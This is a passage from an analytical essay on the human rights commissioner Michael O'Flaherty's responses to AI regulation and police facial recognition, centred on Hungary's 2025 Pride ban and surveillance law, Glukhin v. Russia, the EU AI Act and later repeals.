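The convention's flexible wording has so far attracted signatories, but hardly any have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. No EU member state has signed in its own name.

In October 2026 the treaty was still not in force, because only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, one fewer than the first draft required, and will take effect about three months after enough others have ratified. After more than two years, none of the non-European countries for which negotiators loosened the text had ratified it, though slow ratification is common and a stricter treaty might have attracted even fewer governments. O'Flaherty has called on states to ratify. Until enough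 of them do, Article 16(4) does not oblige any government to assess its cameras.

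## O'Flaherty since 2024: facial recognition at protests and the defence of AI rules

O'Flaherty, an Irish human rights lawyer, already knew the subject when he became Commissioner. He had run the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights since December 2015, and the agency published its paper on police facial recognition in November 2019. Besides warning about false matches and protest, the paper recommended that governments introduce a clear and detailed legal framework, impact assessments and independent monitoring. It did not call for a ban. This approach was close to the one Mijatović had recommended six months earlier. The paper was not a personal statement by O'Flaherty, but he has largely kept to its approach as Commissioner. A Hungarian law passed a year into his term tested that approach.

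### Hungary's amendments of March 2025

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended its laws on assemblies, petty offences and facial recognition within 24 hours and without consulting the public. Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2025), who work for four civil liberties groups, describe the changes in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*. The police must now ban any assembly that "promotes or displays" homosexuality or gender reassignment in breach of the country's child protection act, which in effect outlaws Pride marches. Anyone who attends a banned march commits a petty offence, for which Euronews (2025) put the fine at 200,000 forints, about €500. Organisers risk up to a year in prison, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

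Hungarian police could already use facial recognition for infractions that carry a custodial sentence. The amendments extended this to all infractions, including jaywalking, as Civic Space Watch's *Law bans Pride and expands facial recognition surveillance* explains. In a November 2025 submission to the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other rights groups said that the authorities collect the fines as if they were taxes and that people have no effective remedy. The lack of a remedy is a serious defect if the software identifies the wrong person.

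The system searches a register of biometric templates rather than a watchlist. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the register, which is made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences and from some criminal and asylum records. The police submit a still image, and the software returns codes for the five closest matches, at least four of which are always the wrong person. An officer then decides which of them, if any, is the suspect.

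Keeping the list of wanted people short and deleting the faces that do not match are two of the usual safeguards, but they do very little at a banned march. Everyone present is a suspect, so the police have no reason to keep the list short. Most Hungarian marchers will be in the register, so their faces will match.

### The letter to the Speaker

O'Flaherty wrote to László Kövér, the Speaker of the National Assembly, on 24 March, six days after the vote. The Council of Europe (2025) published the letter on 2 April. Most of it is about the ban on Pride and a proposed constitutional amendment, but one paragraph addresses facial recognition.

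In that paragraph he noted that the law authorises the police to use the software to identify people at assemblies, and he drew the Speaker's attention to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia*. He wrote that the Court had "underlined the importance of procedural safeguards" and had found that Russia violated Article 8, on private life, by using "highly intrusive" technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters over a misdemeanour. He added that such use could deter people from speaking and assembling, and that the Court considered it "incompatible with the ideals and values of democratic society".

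O'Flaherty asked members of parliament to "initiate a reconsideration" of the amendment on assemblies as a whole, and not to adopt the constitutional amendment and the other pending changes. He made no separate request about Hungary's facial recognition rule and did not tell the Speaker outright that it breaks the European Convention on Human Rights. The press release, *Hungary should reconsider the law on assemblies* (2025), also uses milder language about the police powers, which are a matter of "concern", than about the banning of peaceful LGBTI events, which "violates" freedom of assembly.

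His choice is understandable, because the government wanted facial recognition largely to enforce the ban. But a parliament could drop the ban, keep the wider police power and still claim to have done most of what he asked.

Kövér replied, and O'Flaherty thanked him in a letter of 27 May about a different bill, on foreign-funded organisations (Council of Europe, 2025). But parliament had not reconsidered the changes. It had adopted the constitutional amendment on 14 April, and the new rules on assemblies and facial recognition had taken effect the next day.

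### What *Glukhin v. Russia* decided

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of the journey on Telegram and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. They arrested him in the underground a week after the journey, apparently with the help of live cameras. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

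In July 2023 the European Court held that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and his right to private life. He could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, but the judges accepted that they had, partly because Russian law neither required the police to record its use nor gave him any way to find out.

In the judgment, the Court criticised Russia's rules for lacking limits and safeguards, and said that safeguards matter even more for live facial recognition. This suggests that a better law might satisfy the Court. But the Court also found no pressing social need to use facial recognition to identify a peaceful demonstrator over a minor offence, and better drafting would not change that. O'Flaherty's paragraph uses both arguments. If he had relied only on the second, he would have come close to calling for a ban on facial recognition against peaceful protesters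 who have committed minor offences.

Hungary's law is hard to defend on either reading. The offence is petty, the march is peaceful, and Simon and colleagues found no technical or procedural safeguards for police operations in the law. The consequences are milder than in Glukhin's case, since he was arrested and a Hungarian marcher mostly risks a fine. But the Russian police were looking for one man, while the Hungarian rules allow the police to identify a whole crowd. The judgment does not rule out facial recognition at every demonstration, and the police would have a much stronger case for using it to find someone who had stabbed a marcher.

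### Is Hungary's system "real-time"?

Unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's AI Act explicitly bans the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The ban, in Article 5(1)(h), has applied since 2 February 2025. The police may still use the technology to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve. Going to a banned march fits none of the exceptions. The Act only sets conditions for retrospective identification, so whether the ban covers Hungary's system depends largely on whether it works in real time.

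Simon and colleagues argue that the software is real-time, although it looks retrospective because it analyses still images one at a time. The Act's definition of real-time includes "limited short delays", and under the European Commission's guidelines an identification counts as real-time unless the person has probably left the scene. Simon and colleagues read the amended law as allowing police at a demonstration to connect directly to the institute's system and open proceedings on the spot. They acknowledged that some of this was assumption, and had asked the Hungarian police and the EU's AI Office for the technical details.

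Suppose an officer photographs a marcher, receives five possible matches within a minute and issues a fine ten minutes after taking the photograph, while the march is still going on. Under the guidelines, this is real-time identification, even though the software processed only a photograph. If the police instead go through their footage the following Monday and post the fines, the identification is retrospective and Article 5(1)(h) does not apply.

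The campaigners' argument is convincing for fines issued on the spot but weak for fines sent by post. Posting fines is the more practical way to punish a large crowd, since the police do not have to stop anyone. A person deciding whether to march has the same reason to stay at home in either case, as the EU's data protection bodies argued in 2021.

The word "criminal" is also disputed. The ban covers the policing of criminal offences, and a government could argue that an infraction is not one. Simon and colleagues answer that the EU's Court of Justice considers an offence's classification in national law, its nature and the severity of its penalty. They add that Hungary's own data protection law treats infraction proceedings as criminal. They seem to be right, because otherwise a government could avoid the ban by relabelling the offence.

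Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who monitors the AI Act, told Euronews that Hungary's plan would breach the Act and EU data protection rules. Seventeen EU countries asked Hungary to revise the measures, and the European Commission looked into them, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ+ surveillance*. O'Flaherty did not mention the AI Act in his letter. His job is to promote the Council of Europe's standards, which also gave him a stronger argument in this case because *Glukhin* does not depend on how quickly the police find a match.

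### From the banned march to the repeal of October 2026

The police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but it went ahead and became the largest in the city's history. Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, gives an estimate of a quarter of a million people, while the organisers claimed 350,000 to 400,000. The police did not intervene. The turnout is limited evidence against the chilling effect, because nobody counted those who stayed away, and people may feel safer breaking a ban with hundreds of thousands of others and the mayor on their side than at a small march in a provincial town.

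O'Flaherty spoke in Budapest that month. Prosecutors later charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a banned Pride march in Pécs. In February 2026, O'Flaherty issued a statement on the prosecutions of organisers.

Two events that April had more effect than any of O'Flaherty's interventions. Viktor Orbán's party lost the parliamentary election to Péter Magyar's, and on 21 April the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the clause on homosexuality and gender identity in Hungary's child protection act breached EU law. Prosecutors dropped both cases because of the ruling, Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*.

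The police allowed the 2026 march, but the law they had used to ban the 2025 march was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Czene that the police had not explained why they found grounds for a ban in 2025 but not in 2026. He argued that if they were simply following the government of the day, they could do so again. According to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026), civil society groups had asked the new government to repeal the rules. In RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026), Magyar said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules, and that the government would amend them if professional or civil groups thought it necessary.

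On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ content from the child protection act. The vote was 139 to 51, according to Bayer (2026) in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*. The ban on assemblies depends on those restrictions, so it probably now prohibits little.

The facial recognition rule covers every infraction and does not depend on the child protection act. In June the radio journalist Kárpáti repeated a warning from the news site EUobserver that the rules allowing biometric surveillance were still in force (*Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*). The October vote dealt with child protection, and Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that human rights advocates wanted a review of other discriminatory provisions from Orbán's time. Unless parliament has changed the facial recognition rule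 separately, Hungarian police can still check the faces of jaywalkers, or of people at demonstrations banned for other reasons, against the national register.

### Seven elements of oversight

O'Flaherty set out his general position on AI in *Keynote address* (2025), a speech to a parliamentary conference in London on 15 December 2025. He listed seven requirements for effective oversight and, for most of them, said how well states were doing.

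He began with scope, saying that states had "more or less" managed a wide definition of AI but were "not so good" at covering companies as well as public authorities. He said of security and military uses, "We are bad at that." He was in effect criticising the AI Convention's exemptions for national security and defence, although he did not make the connection himself. Earlier in the speech he had called the treaty groundbreaking and told states to ratify it, because "it comes to nothing" until they do.

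He also said that oversight should cover the full range of risks to people, with human rights treaties as the guide, and should test systems throughout their working life. Governments and companies find this testing hard, he said, and he recommended HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He wanted regulators to have strong mandates, enough money and expertise, and suggested giving national human rights institutions a formal role, as Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark had done. He added that people whose rights are violated need remedies and should be told about them.

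The last two elements were human control and access to the algorithms. He said "there is no circumstance" in which a machine may work without oversight, and that the people overseeing it must be capable of doing so and must not start to treat the software as a friend. He also dismissed the industry's claim that nobody can see inside its systems.

In the speech, O'Flaherty did not mention facial recognition, call for a ban on any use of AI, or repeat Mijatović's demand from the previous year for criteria on which uses to ban. His rule on human control would forbid a fully automatic system but not Hungary's, where an officer chooses among the five candidates. His demand for remedies would be more help to a marcher who is fined after being mistaken for someone else.

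### A call to prohibit in the Chair's Notes

Three months later, on 17 March 2026, O'Flaherty published a document that does call for prohibitions. *Governing generative AI: closing the gaps to protect human rights* contains his Chair's Notes on a consultation with civil society organisations that he chaired on 6 and 7 November 2025. According to the Council of Europe's press release, it urges authorities to build safety into all AI products that children use and "to prohibit AI uses that carry a serious risk of human rights violations".

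It is hard to say how far the call for prohibitions is O'Flaherty's own position. The press release attributes the alarm about simpler AI rules, industry lobbying and the shortage of money for civil society to the participants, while his quoted statements concern deregulation and enforcement. The call for prohibitions appears among the report's main findings, but not in his quotations. It is also missing from the report's four recommended areas of action: funded participation for civil society, access to data, money for oversight bodies, and digital literacy together with human rights compliance. He published the report under his own name and presumably does not object to the call, but it is weaker evidence of his view than a statement in a speech or letter would be.

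The wording names no technology and does not specify who measures a "serious risk" or how, which was the gap Mijatović wanted the AI Convention to close. After *Glukhin*, a government could hardly deny that identifying peaceful marchers in order to fine them carries a serious risk of violating their rights. It is much more debatable whether using a camera to look for ten violent suspects at a railway station carries such a risk.

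### Simplification and innovation

O'Flaherty has put more effort into defending existing rules than into asking for new prohibitions. On 19 November 2025, less than two weeks after his consultation, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital laws that would, among other things, postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

The case for simplifying the rules is serious. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, which made the rules hard to follow. Companies may also have to report similar information under the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Small companies fall behind on this work, which large ones can hire lawyers to do. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that such burdens hold back the continent's technology companies.

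O'Flaherty does not reject simplification outright. "Simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards", he said when he released the Chair's Notes, and he warned that "if not handled with care" it could give the public the impression that human rights come second to deregulation. Letting a company file one report instead of two removes no safeguard. A delay is harder to classify, because the safeguard remains in law but protects nobody until it takes effect. He also argued that public trust requires consistent enforcement of the existing laws.

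In London he had gone further and called it a "myth" that regulation stifles innovation. He imagined Henry Ford telling Parliament in 1900 that cars would regulate themselves and needed no rules of the road. He also pointed to China, which he said has "the most regulated AI industry on Earth" and still one of the most creative. He conceded that Europe lags behind the United States, but cited the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, a risk-averse culture, restrictive immigration policies and the lack of a single digital market.

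The Chinese example is the weakest part of his reply. It shows that a heavily regulated industry can innovate, but many of China's rules control what AI systems may output and do little to limit the state's own surveillance. Bradford's list is better evidence, although it does not prove that AI rules have no economic cost. Part of the list also supports his opponents, since a company that must deal with 27 national markets has good reason to want simpler rules.

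The economic argument is weak, however, for police facial recognition. A start-up may need more time to prepare its paperwork, but the police face no foreign competitors. The AI Act classes retrospective identification as high-risk, so the main effect of the proposed delay on policing would be to allow searches of recorded crowds, like Hungary's, for longer without the Act's conditions.
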